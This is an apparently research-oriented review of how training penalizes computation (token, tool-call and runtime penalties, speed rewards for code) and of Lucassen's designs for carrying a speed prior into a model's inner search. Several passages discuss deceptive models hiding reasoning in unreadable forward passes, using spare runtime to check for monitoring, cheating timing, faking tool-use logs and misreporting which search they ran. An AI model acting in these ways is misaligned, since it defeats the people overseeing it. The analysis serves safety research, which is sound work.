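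A badly chosen token penalty can make a model much less accurate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run that subtracted 0.005 from the reward for each token. On GSM8K, the average response fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. Under this reward, the original model would average 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 on these problems, and the shortened one would average 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. The average is higher because using fewer tokens reduced the penalty by more than the model lost in reward for correct answers.

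A length penalty applies to deceptive reasoning that is too long for one forward pass, because the model has to write it out. But it also rewards the model for doing as much reasoning as it can within each pass, where reasoning adds no tokens and people can't easily read it.

### Charges for tool calls

Tool calls also happen before the score is computed, and several recent training methods penalize them. Most of these methods count the calls and ignore how long each one runs.

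*ASTRA* (2026) shows why developers want some penalty on calls. Its reward combines the share of a task's parts that the agent completes with the number of parts it completes per call. An agent that completes all four parts of a task scores 1 if it uses four calls and 0.67 if it uses eight. Rewarding only completion led the agent to make more and more calls until training collapsed, while rewarding only parts completed per call sharply reduced the number of calls.

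Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, estimate how much waste there is to remove. In 221 attempts at GAIA, a test that requires long sequences of tool use, they judged that 68 percent of all calls were unnecessary. Their method sets a budget of calls for each task before training begins. It then multiplies the reward for a correct answer by

1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))

Here u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus penalties for repeated calls and missing evidence, and γ sets how steeply the reward falls. Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the reward for a correct answer is always between 0.5 and 1.5. One extra call adds 1/3 to u if the budget is three calls, but 1/10 if it is ten.

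The extra penalty for missing evidence is there because the easiest way for a model to avoid a penalty on calls is to make none. In the same study, a model with 27 billion parameters drifted towards making no calls under a conventional efficiency reward but not under the new one, which on GAIA raised the success rate while reducing calls at five of the six settings tried. Other methods have faced the same trade-off. According to *AdaTIR*, an earlier method called OTC lost accuracy when it cut calls, with a 14.2 percent loss in one comparison, while AdaTIR's training cut calls by 44.4 percent on a set of competition problems and gained 6.6 points.

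A penalty per call doesn't discourage slow programs. The 40-year route program and the half-second one each need only one call, so they receive the same penalty. A per-call penalty may even encourage a model to put more work into each call, so training also needs a separate time limit to stop programs that run too long.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) charges for what the calls actually use. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model to pass work to tools and other models, including much larger ones. A successful attempt earns less reward the more money and time it uses relative to other attempts at the same task. The money includes the price of every token the other models read and write, so the trained model is also charged for reasoning it hands to them. An untrained model of the same size relied heavily on GPT-5, the strongest model available. The trained one called GPT-5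 in only about 40 percent of steps on one benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it scored 37.1 percent against 35.1 for GPT-5 and was 2.5 times as efficient. GPT-5 is a different model, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from the charge.

### Fast enough, or as fast as possible

Suppose training limits the route program to ten seconds on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. On 20 cities, Held-Karp passes easily, and the brute-force program fails because it would take 40 years. Finding and writing the brute-force program still takes the model 390 fewer steps, which reduces the penalty by 0.039 at 0.0001 per step. But failing the test loses the whole reward for a correct answer, so if that reward is 1, the model does better with Held-Karp.

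Under the limit, a program only has to be fast enough. An inefficient version of Held-Karp that takes nine seconds scores the same as one that takes half a second, and if it is shorter, the penalty on writing favors it. The limit's effect also depends on the size of the tests. Trying every tour takes about 3 seconds for 13 cities and 44 seconds for 14, so the brute-force program would pass a test suite that stopped at 13.

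A program that needs half a second could also use another nine for hidden work of any kind, including checking whether anyone is monitoring it, without losing any reward. A penalty on a model's maximum runtime has the same weakness on easy inputs.

A reward for measured speed removes this free time, because every second saved raises the score. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewrites an existing program, and its reward for a correct rewrite is the original's running time divided by the new one's. If the original takes nine seconds, a correct rewrite scores 2 if it takes 4.5 seconds and 10 if it takes 0.9 seconds. The score has no upper limit. To save computing time during training, this design also has a time limit, and a rewrite that takes more than three times as long as the original, here 27 seconds, scores zero.

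Other rewards stop increasing beyond a certain speed. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the logarithm of the speedup, so each doubling of speed adds the same amount to the reward, up to a 16-fold speedup. Kt also uses the logarithm of time. Jing and colleagues reward a program for how much of the gap in running time it closes between a basic version and an expert's. If the basic version takes ten seconds and the expert's takes two, a program that takes four gets a reward of 0.75. A program that matches or beats the expert's time gets 1.

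### Output speed with and without a charge

The best comparison comes from Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They trained copies of one model with 7 billion parameters on programming problems, changing the tests and the reward. They then ranked each correct program by speed against programs that people had written for the same problem. The table gives the percentage of all answers that met each standard:

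| Tests and reward in training | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, correctness only | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| More tests, ten-second limit | 46.4 | 19.8 | 8.8 |
| More tests with large inputs, correctness only | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Large inputs, reward proportional to speed | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
| Two-second limit | 46.6 | 22.1 | 10.6 |
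| Half-second limit | 47.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 |
| Must rank in the fastest 30% of human programs | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

The share of correct programs in the faster half was 41 percent with a reward for correctness on the original tests and 68 percent with the ranking requirement, and the model solved about as many problems either way. A loose time limit made almost no difference, as expected if a program only has to be fast enough to pass. Even among the tests with large inputs, 95 percent took less than 1.3 seconds, so few programs came near a limit of two seconds, let alone ten.

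More training on correctness alone didn't make programs faster either. For a 32-billion-parameter version, the share of answers that were correct rose from 49.2 to 54.8 percent between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, but the share that were both correct and in the faster half fell slightly, from 22.2 to 21.1 percent.

The weak result for the reward proportional to speed is more surprising, since in theory it should keep encouraging faster programs after they have met a fixed limit. Chambon and colleagues attribute the result to noisy measurement. When they retimed unchanged programs on the machines running the training, the programs' ranks moved by 41 percentile points on average. Simple thresholds still beat graded rewards after they moved the timing to isolated machines, probably because a threshold hides small timing errors. In one comparison, 29.8 percent of answers were both correct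 and in the faster half with a threshold, compared with 24.3 percent with a graded reward.

Timing noise also limits how well a speed reward can detect hidden work. Chambon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that identical code can appear 1.91 times as fast when timed again. Noise that large would hide a secret check that adds 1 percent to a program's running time. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by running programs on a simulated processor, which gives a program the same time on every run.

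It also matters whether a program must be correct to earn a reward for speed. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded speed separately from correctness, so that a fast but wrong program still earned some reward, the share of correct answers fell to between 36 and 42 percent. When they rewarded only speed, no answers were correct.

Jing and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different model and set of problems. After training on correctness alone, 50.0 percent of the model's programs were correct, but 36.6 percent of those were no faster than the basic version. With their combined reward, 54.6 percent were correct and only 15.0 percent of those were no faster. With a reward for running time alone, 37.9 percent were correct and 16.4 percent of those were no faster. That reward therefore made correct programs faster but did little to help the model write correct ones.

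Two of these results suggest that some of the speed gained in training carries over to problems outside it. On a separate benchmark, the larger speed-trained model in Chambon's study wrote the faster program in 83 percent of comparisons with its correctness-trained counterpart, although its share of correct answers fell from 56.4 to 53.9 percent. Jing and colleagues found a smaller effect, a 3.9 percent improvement in running time on new problems, and don't establish that it is statistically significant. If the effect persists, training may influence the speed of programs that nobody times, which the simple accounting of penalized steps leaves out.

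It is less clear that models learn to find better methods rather than tidier versions of the same one. Chambon's best model improved how running time grows with input size in about 13 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for the fastest human programs. Going from trying every tour to Held-Karp is an improvement of this kind. Models trained for speed wrote about as much reasoning as those trained for correctness, which is some evidence against the idea that a faster solution must take far more reasoning to find, at least for problems where programmers already know fast solutions.

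Training models to write fast code is most advanced for GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics processors. Correctness alone is a poor target because a slow kernel has little value. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model over several rounds of writing, running and revising kernels, with rewards for correctness and speed. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) warns of models that cheat the timing and of "lazy optimization", in which a model produces trivial correct answers instead of real speedups. On one part of the KernelBench benchmark, 31.6 percent of the kernels from *Dr. Kernel* were at least 1.2 times as fast as the standard version, compared with 28.6 percent for GPT-5. *CUDA Agent* (2026) had larger gains, with kernels that beat the ordinary version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on 99 percent of the benchmark's first level,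 according to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026).

In these experiments, programs became much faster when training penalized their running time and hardly changed when it didn't. This strongly supports the view that whether search can escape a runtime penalty by moving into the output depends on whether training also penalizes the output's running time. But the comparisons varied only the penalty on the output, so they don't show that penalizing the model's own computation makes the programs it writes slower.

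### Agents that train other models

A successor agent's runtime is harder to penalize, because most of it comes after any test. The closest cases so far are agents that train other models. In a 2026 Anthropic fellowship project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix faults such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote the code for it. A separate program tested the trained model, and the agent used the score to improve its next attempt, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

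The study measured how much of the gap to perfect performance the trained model closed on each of three to five safety benchmarks. Improving from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark result fails to improve. The study also rejected any model that became clearly worse at general knowledge, school math or following instructions. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

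Each training run could use about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, a limit that again covers building the model but not using it. The trained model did run before the score, during the tests, but its running time was no part of the score. Since a method only changed the parameters of an existing model, the computation per token probably stayed about the same. A model that learned to write three times as much before answering would still have lost nothing, unless a benchmark limited the length of its answers. (The agents weren't themselves being trained here. They used the score to choose their next experiment, so it influenced what they built but not their parameters.)

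A learned optimizer is an older example of training something that then trains other models. VeLO is a network that computes the changes to another network's parameters, replacing a rule written by people. Google researchers trained it to reduce the other network's training loss, using the equivalent of 4,000 months on one specialized chip. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with standard methods on four tasks. On a scale where 1 means always the fastest, VeLO scored 0.19 for time to reach a target training loss, while Adam, the most common method, scored 1.00.

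VeLO takes longer per step than standard methods, and its objective didn't count seconds. That fits the argument for escape, but it isn't the main reason VeLO lost to Adam, because it also lost when the researchers counted steps. They suspect that VeLO doesn't generalize well to tasks unlike those it was trained on. It did beat Adam, 0.71 to 0.24, when they measured the time taken to reach a target on new data. Other researchers have included speed or resource use in the objective for learned optimizers, so a runtime penalty is possible when the thing being built does its work during training.

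The same is true of helpers that an agent launches within an episode. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the developers of Kimi, a Chinese language model, trained it to divide work among several copies of itself. The reward included a term for finishing sooner than one copy working alone and another for making sure every helper finished. The developers reduced both terms to zero during training so that the model couldn't earn reward by launching helpers it didn't need. By the end, only the result of the task counted, so the final stage of training didn't directly penalize the helpers' running time, even though they ran entirely within the episode.

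Directly penalizing the runtime of an agent that will work for months would require a training episode that also lasts for months. A shorter test can measure only how fast the agent works at first.

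## Training designs that charge for the solution a search finds

Training can time a program that a model submits, but a solution that the model finds and runs within its own computation is harder to penalize specifically, because it may be a tiny part of the computation that the penalty covers. In 2022 James Lucassen, an alignment researcher mentored by Hubinger, spent a summer looking for training designs that would penalize such a solution effectively, and reported that roughly none of them worked. The designs failed for different reasons, and some of the problems look easier to fix than others.

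### A preference that reproduces itself

Let P be a preference over programs, such as a penalty of one bit for each doubling of running time. Training under P selects a model, and if that model searches for programs, its search applies some preference Q. Forwarding requires P to be a fixed point, meaning that Q is the same as P. The search that scores best under such a P would apply P to its own candidates, including any that were themselves searches.

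There is some reason to hope that selecting for a certain mixture of speed and simplicity would produce searches that favor the same mixture. Selecting for speed tends to produce searches that favor simple programs, while selecting for simplicity tends to produce searches that give some weight to speed. Suppose the weight on speed runs from 0 to 1, and call it the outer weight when we select searches and the inner weight when those searches select programs. If an outer weight of 0 leads to an inner weight above 0, and an outer weight of 1 leads to an inner weight below 1, then the two weights must be equal somewhere in between, provided that the inner weight changes continuously with the outer weight.

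The inner weight may not change gradually with the outer weight. Training picks the single best search, and a tiny change in the outer weight can make a very different search the best. For example, the inner weight might be 0.8 for every outer weight below 0.5, and 0.2 for every outer weight from 0.5 upwards. The two weights would then never be equal, so there would be no fixed point. Lucassen couldn't prove that a fixed point exists, largely because of these jumps.

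In Christiano's toy model, training adds c bits for each doubling of running time. For a search that needs 2^(aL) trials to find a program of L bits, each doubling is equivalent to 1/a bits. The two rates match when c = 1/a, and the penalty then reproduces itself in the search. For brute force, a is 1, so the ordinary speed prior of one bit per doubling reproduces itself. For a local search that needs only 2^(L/2) trials, the penalty that does so is two bits per doubling. Developers would therefore need to know how good the best available search is to set the penalty. *Exorcizing the speed prior* describes the worst case for this kind of argument as one where some effective methods don't look like search and nobody knows what they all are, since training would then favor them.

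A fixed point wouldn't rule out deception by itself, either. In the earlier example, the honest policy has 30 bits and runs for 100 steps, while the deceptive one has 28 bits and runs for 110. At one bit per doubling of runtime, the honest policy scores about 36.6 and the deceptive one about 34.8. Lower is better, so a speed prior that forwarded its preferences perfectly would forward a preference for the deceptive policy. The honest policy wins only if each doubling adds more than about 14.5 bits. A search with that preference would do very little searching, because by the formula above it would find a 28-bit program in about four trials.

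### Running programs side by side

Lucassen's first attempt assumed that the inner search works by dovetailing, the method of running candidates side by side. Suppose that in each round the search adds A programs from its list and then runs every program added so far for B steps. A program at place p on the list that needs t steps will finish in about round

p/A + t/B

and the search returns whichever working program finishes first. The ratio of B to A determines how much speed matters. In the earlier example, program 100 needed 10,000 steps and program 500 needed 100. With A and B both 1, program 500 finishes first, at around round 600. If B is 100, program 100 finishes in round 200 and program 500 in round 501, so the search returns the slower program.

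The question about forwarding is now whether there is a ratio such that training with that balance between speed and length selects a search that uses the same ratio. To answer it, we need to know how long each search takes. The number of running programs grows steadily, so a search that ends in round R takes roughly ABR²/2 steps, which is 180,000 for the first setting and two million for the second.

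The fastest ratio depends on where the solution is. For a solution at place p that needs t steps, the total is lowest, at about 2pt, when B/A equals t/p. To find program 500 fastest, the search should run one step for every five programs it adds. To find program 100 fastest, it should run 100 steps for every program. So developers can't work out the best ratio without knowing what the search will find. The search also returns the same program over a range of ratios, then abruptly switches to another.

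Code length adds more jumps, because a ratio of 1:1 takes almost no bits to store, while the nearly equal 63:64 takes about 12. Lucassen did not settle in general whether dovetailing forwards the runtime penalty to the solution a search finds.

A trained model probably wouldn't search by dovetailing, because a speed penalty favors searches that use information about which programs are promising, and dovetailing uses none. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) calculate how much such information can help when a solver can check its answers. Each bit of information that the training data share with the solution can at most double the search speed, so twenty shared bits can make the search about a million times faster. In effect, training moves likely solutions up the list, so the programs that the search favors would keep changing as the model learned.

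### Circuits that can't share results

The minimal-circuits argument relies on the fact that the smallest circuit for a whole job can contain parts that aren't the smallest for their own jobs, such as a general search shared by many tasks. Lucassen's second design prevents this sharing by using tree circuits, in which a gate can send its output to only one other gate, rather than to many as in an ordinary circuit. The circuit may still copy its original inputs freely.

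Each part of the job then needs its own gates. If one part were larger than necessary, swapping in the smallest version would shrink the whole circuit without affecting anything else. The smallest tree must therefore consist of the smallest possible parts, so the preference for small circuits applies to every part. Lucassen had only a sketch of a proof, but considered this the one design that seemed to forward the preference to its parts.

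A tree has to repeat a calculation every time it uses the result. If a calculation has 20 stages of one gate each, and each stage uses the previous stage's result twice, a circuit that can share results needs 20 gates. A tree needs over a million, unless there is some shortcut. Even a circuit that adds single bits normally reuses an intermediate result. A tree also grows with every hypothesis it can evaluate, so the smallest one may do little more than store the training tasks. Lucassen suspected that this design rules out generalization almost entirely.

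One possible fix is to let the model reuse results but penalize it as if it had recomputed them. In a neural network, where almost every unit feeds many others, nobody knows how to calculate that penalty.

*training trace priors and speed priors* considers a different restriction, which penalizes any gate whose output stays the same throughout training. The penalty is aimed at a gate that decides whether to defect, which in the simplest case outputs "no" on every training input and "yes" later. According to the post, this penalty would probably push an inner search towards complex programs. Suppose the search sends each candidate along 64 wires to the part of the circuit that runs it, and a simple candidate needs only 40. Holding the other 24 wires constant incurs the penalty, and filling them with random values would probably damage the program. The easiest way to avoid both problems is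 to search only among programs that use all 64 wires.

This preference doesn't lead to the same inner preference, but it might lead to a better one than a speed penalty does, because complex programs can at least represent complicated human values. According to the post, the gain in safety could be quite small, because nothing makes the search likely to reach a program with the right values first.

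### A discount on testing candidates

Lucassen's third design starts from the formula for a search's runtime penalty, in which testing the candidates usually adds far more than the final run of the winning candidate. If training penalized the tests less, the final run would make up more of the total penalty.

Developers can't tell which steps inside a network are trials of candidate programs, so they would provide an external evaluator for those trials. The model submits a program, and the evaluator runs it on a large set of examples chosen by the developers and returns its average error. Steps inside the evaluator incur only a fraction of the normal penalty, so training favors using it. Because the evaluator returns only an average, the model can't easily use it to run the selected program on the real input, so that final run still incurs the full penalty.

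For the earlier search through 1,000 candidates, a thousandfold discount on running and scoring them changes the charges like this:

| | Full charge | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 1,000 candidates | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Running them | 100,000 | 100 |
| Scoring them | 5,000 | 5 |
| Running the winner | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 115,100 | 10,205 |
| Winner's share of the total | 0.09% | 0.98% |

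The winner's share rises more than tenfold but is still only about 1 percent, because generating candidates now accounts for nearly all of the total. Reducing the evaluator's contribution further would barely help, since the total would be 10,100 even if the evaluator added nothing.

The discount also removes most of the pressure to make candidates faster. Without the discount, making every candidate twice as fast saves 50,050 steps out of 115,100. With it, the same change saves 100 out of 10,205, while halving the time spent generating candidates saves 5,000. Training would then favor programs that are quick to generate, which are likely to be simple. On these numbers, developers would be better off without the discount.

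The design works better if the model generates very few candidates. With five candidates, the total penalty is about 151 steps, and running the winning one accounts for two thirds of that. But a model that can find a good program in five attempts has already done most of its searching during training.

Another problem is that a candidate may itself contain a search, which would escape the penalty if evaluation were exempt. Lucassen therefore suggests a discount that compounds at each level, so that some penalty always remains. With a thousandfold discount per level, though, a step two levels down incurs only a millionth of the usual penalty. A model could also disguise other work as evaluation. It might submit a "program" that solves a hard part of the real task and encodes the solution in its error rate, which would reduce the penalty on the final run. Lucassen expected that developers would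 probably notice this. Finally, developers need suitable examples for every sub-problem the model might search on, and for most real tasks nobody knows what the sub-problems are.

### Handing the search to a separate stage

In the fourth design, the model outputs a bit along with either an answer or a program. If the bit is 0, the training system treats the other output as the model's answer. If it is 1, the training system runs the other output as a program on the task, and that program also outputs a bit along with an answer or another program. This repeats until the model or a program gives an answer, and training penalizes only the running time of whichever one gave it.

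In the example with 1,000 candidates, a model that searches internally and then answers is penalized for 115,100 steps, while one that outputs the winning program is penalized for 100. The model therefore has a strong incentive to output the program, and halving the program's running time now halves the penalty. A runtime penalty normally excludes the running time of a program that the model outputs, but here that running time is all that counts. For the tour of 20 cities, the penalty would strongly favor Held-Karp, and the few hundred steps saved by thinking of the slow method would not reduce it.

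The flaw in this design is that the model has already seen the task when it outputs a program. It can search for any length of time without penalty, run the solution it finds, and output a program that only prints the answer. The penalty is then for a step or two, however slow the solution was. A deceptive model could also do all its reasoning about training in the unpenalized stage.

Hiding the task from the first stage would prevent this, but the first stage then couldn't choose a method to suit it. Lucassen wanted to give the first stage partial information about the task but didn't find a good candidate. For the delivery van, this information might be the number of stops and a rough description of the area, without the addresses.

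Programming exercises suggest that this is possible for some tasks. The model reads a description of the problem and writes a program, which the training system usually runs on test inputs the model hasn't seen, so a program that prints one stored answer will fail. Existing speed rewards for code rely on this arrangement and make programs faster. The method is harder to apply to a one-off question, because there are no other inputs to test the program on.

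The design also lets the earlier stages use unlimited time and memory, which no developer could provide. A light penalty on those stages would help, but it would also favor considering fewer programs, and the fast ones might be among those dropped. Lucassen thought this might be an easier version of the forwarding problem, because the earlier stages would only have to keep fast programs available, and the penalty on the last stage would then select for them.

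The nearest existing systems are language models that can either answer in text or write code and have it run. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, found that these models often chose badly between the two. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and very large ones correctly with code, but made mistakes with numbers in between, sometimes because it used text when it needed code. In a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to 24, GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote code that only checked an expression it had already guessed, while a typical correct program from the older GPT-3.5 tried the possible combinations.

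Lucassen worried about precomputed answers, which are similar to code that checks a guess. These models weren't avoiding a penalty, though, because the experiment didn't penalize running time. Current models may choose better. *CodeSteer* (2025) uses a simple checker that scans a program for features such as loops, searches and permutations and gives it a complexity score. A similar checker could flag programs that only print an answer, although a short, pointless loop might fool it.

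### Searching on the outside and rewarding safe search

Christiano has suggested letting the base optimizer learn directly what the inner search would have found. A model might contain the instruction "search for a program with this property and run it". If the base optimizer could represent the hypothesis that some fast program has the property, it could search through the fast programs itself and apply its own penalty to the one it chose. Similarly, if the model would have used a clever local search, the base optimizer would learn that the method works and then use it to find a program, instead of selecting a model that contains both the method and its eventual result.

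One reader replied that this shouldn't take long, because an inner search can give each candidate only a small part of the total time. In the earlier example of searches within searches, training would have to unwrap two or three levels at most.

Such a design would also have to find the search. In Christiano's example the search is an explicit instruction, but in a neural network it is spread across many parameters and mixed with heuristics. Tracing the planning in a small Sokoban network took several studies, and researchers still disagree about whether that planning counts as search. Christiano was also uneasy about the whole approach and said he had only a shaky grasp of why penalizing computation is reasonable.

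Christiano's other idea relies on the people who score the model. Suppose developers have a safe search, meaning a way of training that heavily penalizes computation, never produces deceptive models, and performs as well as ordinary training. A model trained this way might still run an unsafe search of its own. For example, if someone asks whether a dam will need replacing within 30 years, the model might search for a predictor that fits past cases and report its forecast.

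The evaluator can't wait 30 years to check the forecast, so they have to judge it by how the model reached it. A predictor found by a safe search might fit the past cases equally well but give a different forecast. An evaluator who understands why safe search is safer will trust this second forecast more and score it higher. Training then rewards the model for using safe search internally, even if the penalty on its computation would never have done so.

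This only works if safe search is competitive, since otherwise the model gives up too much accuracy by using it. Christiano considers it totally unclear whether a speed-based method can be applied level by level like this, but plausible enough that the minimal-circuits counterexample shouldn't discourage researchers. The evaluator also has to know which search the model ran. A model that runs an unsafe search and reports a safe one would earn the same score, so the idea may depend on tools for inspecting the model's computation. With good enough tools, developers could perhaps apply the penalty to the chosen solution directly.

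### Giving the model a safe search tool

Developers could also build a safe search themselves and give it to the model. The argument is that searching for programs helps with many tasks, the searches that are easiest to learn may be dangerous, and ordinary training doesn't distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest. A model that already has a good search tool may not need to develop its own. The tool might, for instance, search only among programs that aren't deceptive, or be an optimizer that never suggests a dangerous action. Developers could also build a preference for speed directly into the tool instead of relying on a penalty to produce it.

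One failure listed in the proposal is that a very capable model might develop a better search than the one it was given. Developers could log how often the model uses the provided search tool and treat a drop in larger models as a warning. In principle, a deceptive model could make pointless calls to keep the log looking normal. According to the proposal, this is less likely than ordinary deception, because the deceptive part would be a newly formed inner search that would have to know its survival depended on those calls.

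The model may also be unable to put its problems into the form the tool requires. The most worrying possibility is that it uses a weak tool as a component of a stronger and more dangerous one, which would be hard to detect or plan for.

*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports that reasoning models with a code interpreter tended to work through complicated calculations in text first and use code only to verify them. They also sometimes treated correct output from the code as unreliable. When a model began a tedious calculation in text, the researchers inserted a hint that Python would be simpler. They then trained the model further on successful solutions that were free of these habits.

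Training can also reduce unnecessary tool use. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained a second network to judge each part of an attempt separately, so that the model learned when its own knowledge was enough. On questions that a 7-billion-parameter model could answer from its own knowledge, it used tools 53 percent less than a model trained with an earlier method, and its accuracy was 9.8 points higher.

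Developers have considerable influence over when a model uses a tool. But a model could call the safe tool regularly and still run its own search inside a forward pass, which is much harder to detect than arithmetic done in text.

### Later work on forwarding

No published experiment seems to have tested any of these designs as a whole. The late-2022 literature review that compared definitions of speed also proposed a new design, which is meant only to penalize the last algorithm in the chain, however many levels of search come before it. This design drops the goal of finding a fixed point.

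Before each update, training would pause, make copies of the model, and train each copy to give the best different answer it can in slightly less time. Suppose the last algorithm takes 100 steps. A copy with 10 fewer steps can't finish it, and a copy with 128 fewer can't start it, so it has to use the result of an earlier candidate. Training could try cuts of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps, then narrow the range to find where the last algorithm began, and penalize only those 100 steps.

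This design would require at least eight extra training runs for a single task at a single update, so the review presents it only as a sign that a solution might exist in principle. It fails if the candidates run side by side, because then the last algorithm has no clear starting point. A deceptive algorithm could also arrange its work to look like two algorithms, so that training penalized only the second. Varying the cuts at random might expose this, but developers would then be working against a model that was trying to deceive them.

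The review also gives a reason to doubt any design that appears to work perfectly. If training could efficiently find the smallest circuit for any task, a conjecture in complexity theory implies that private-key cryptography would be impossible.

Another line of research uses training data to influence which solutions a network favors internally. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained networks on sequences generated by random programs to teach them to approximate Solomonoff's theory of prediction. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) analyzes this approach when the programs have limited length and running time. The trained network is supposed to weight possible explanations of a sequence by how common they were in training. Suppose two programs fit a sequence so far, and the fast one generated training data three times as often as the slow one. The best prediction then gives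 the fast program's continuation a probability of 75 percent. The network learns this preference without any penalty on computation, because the preference improves its predictions.

This gives developers unusually direct control over an inner preference, but that preference concerns which program produced the data. The network doesn't have to run that program, so its own method of prediction could still be slow. Leaving slow programs out of the training data could also backfire. The paper proves that predictions remain reliable when the mix of programs changes, as long as no program becomes more common by more than a fixed factor. Any increase from zero exceeds that factor, so the guarantee doesn't cover programs that were absent from training and appear later.
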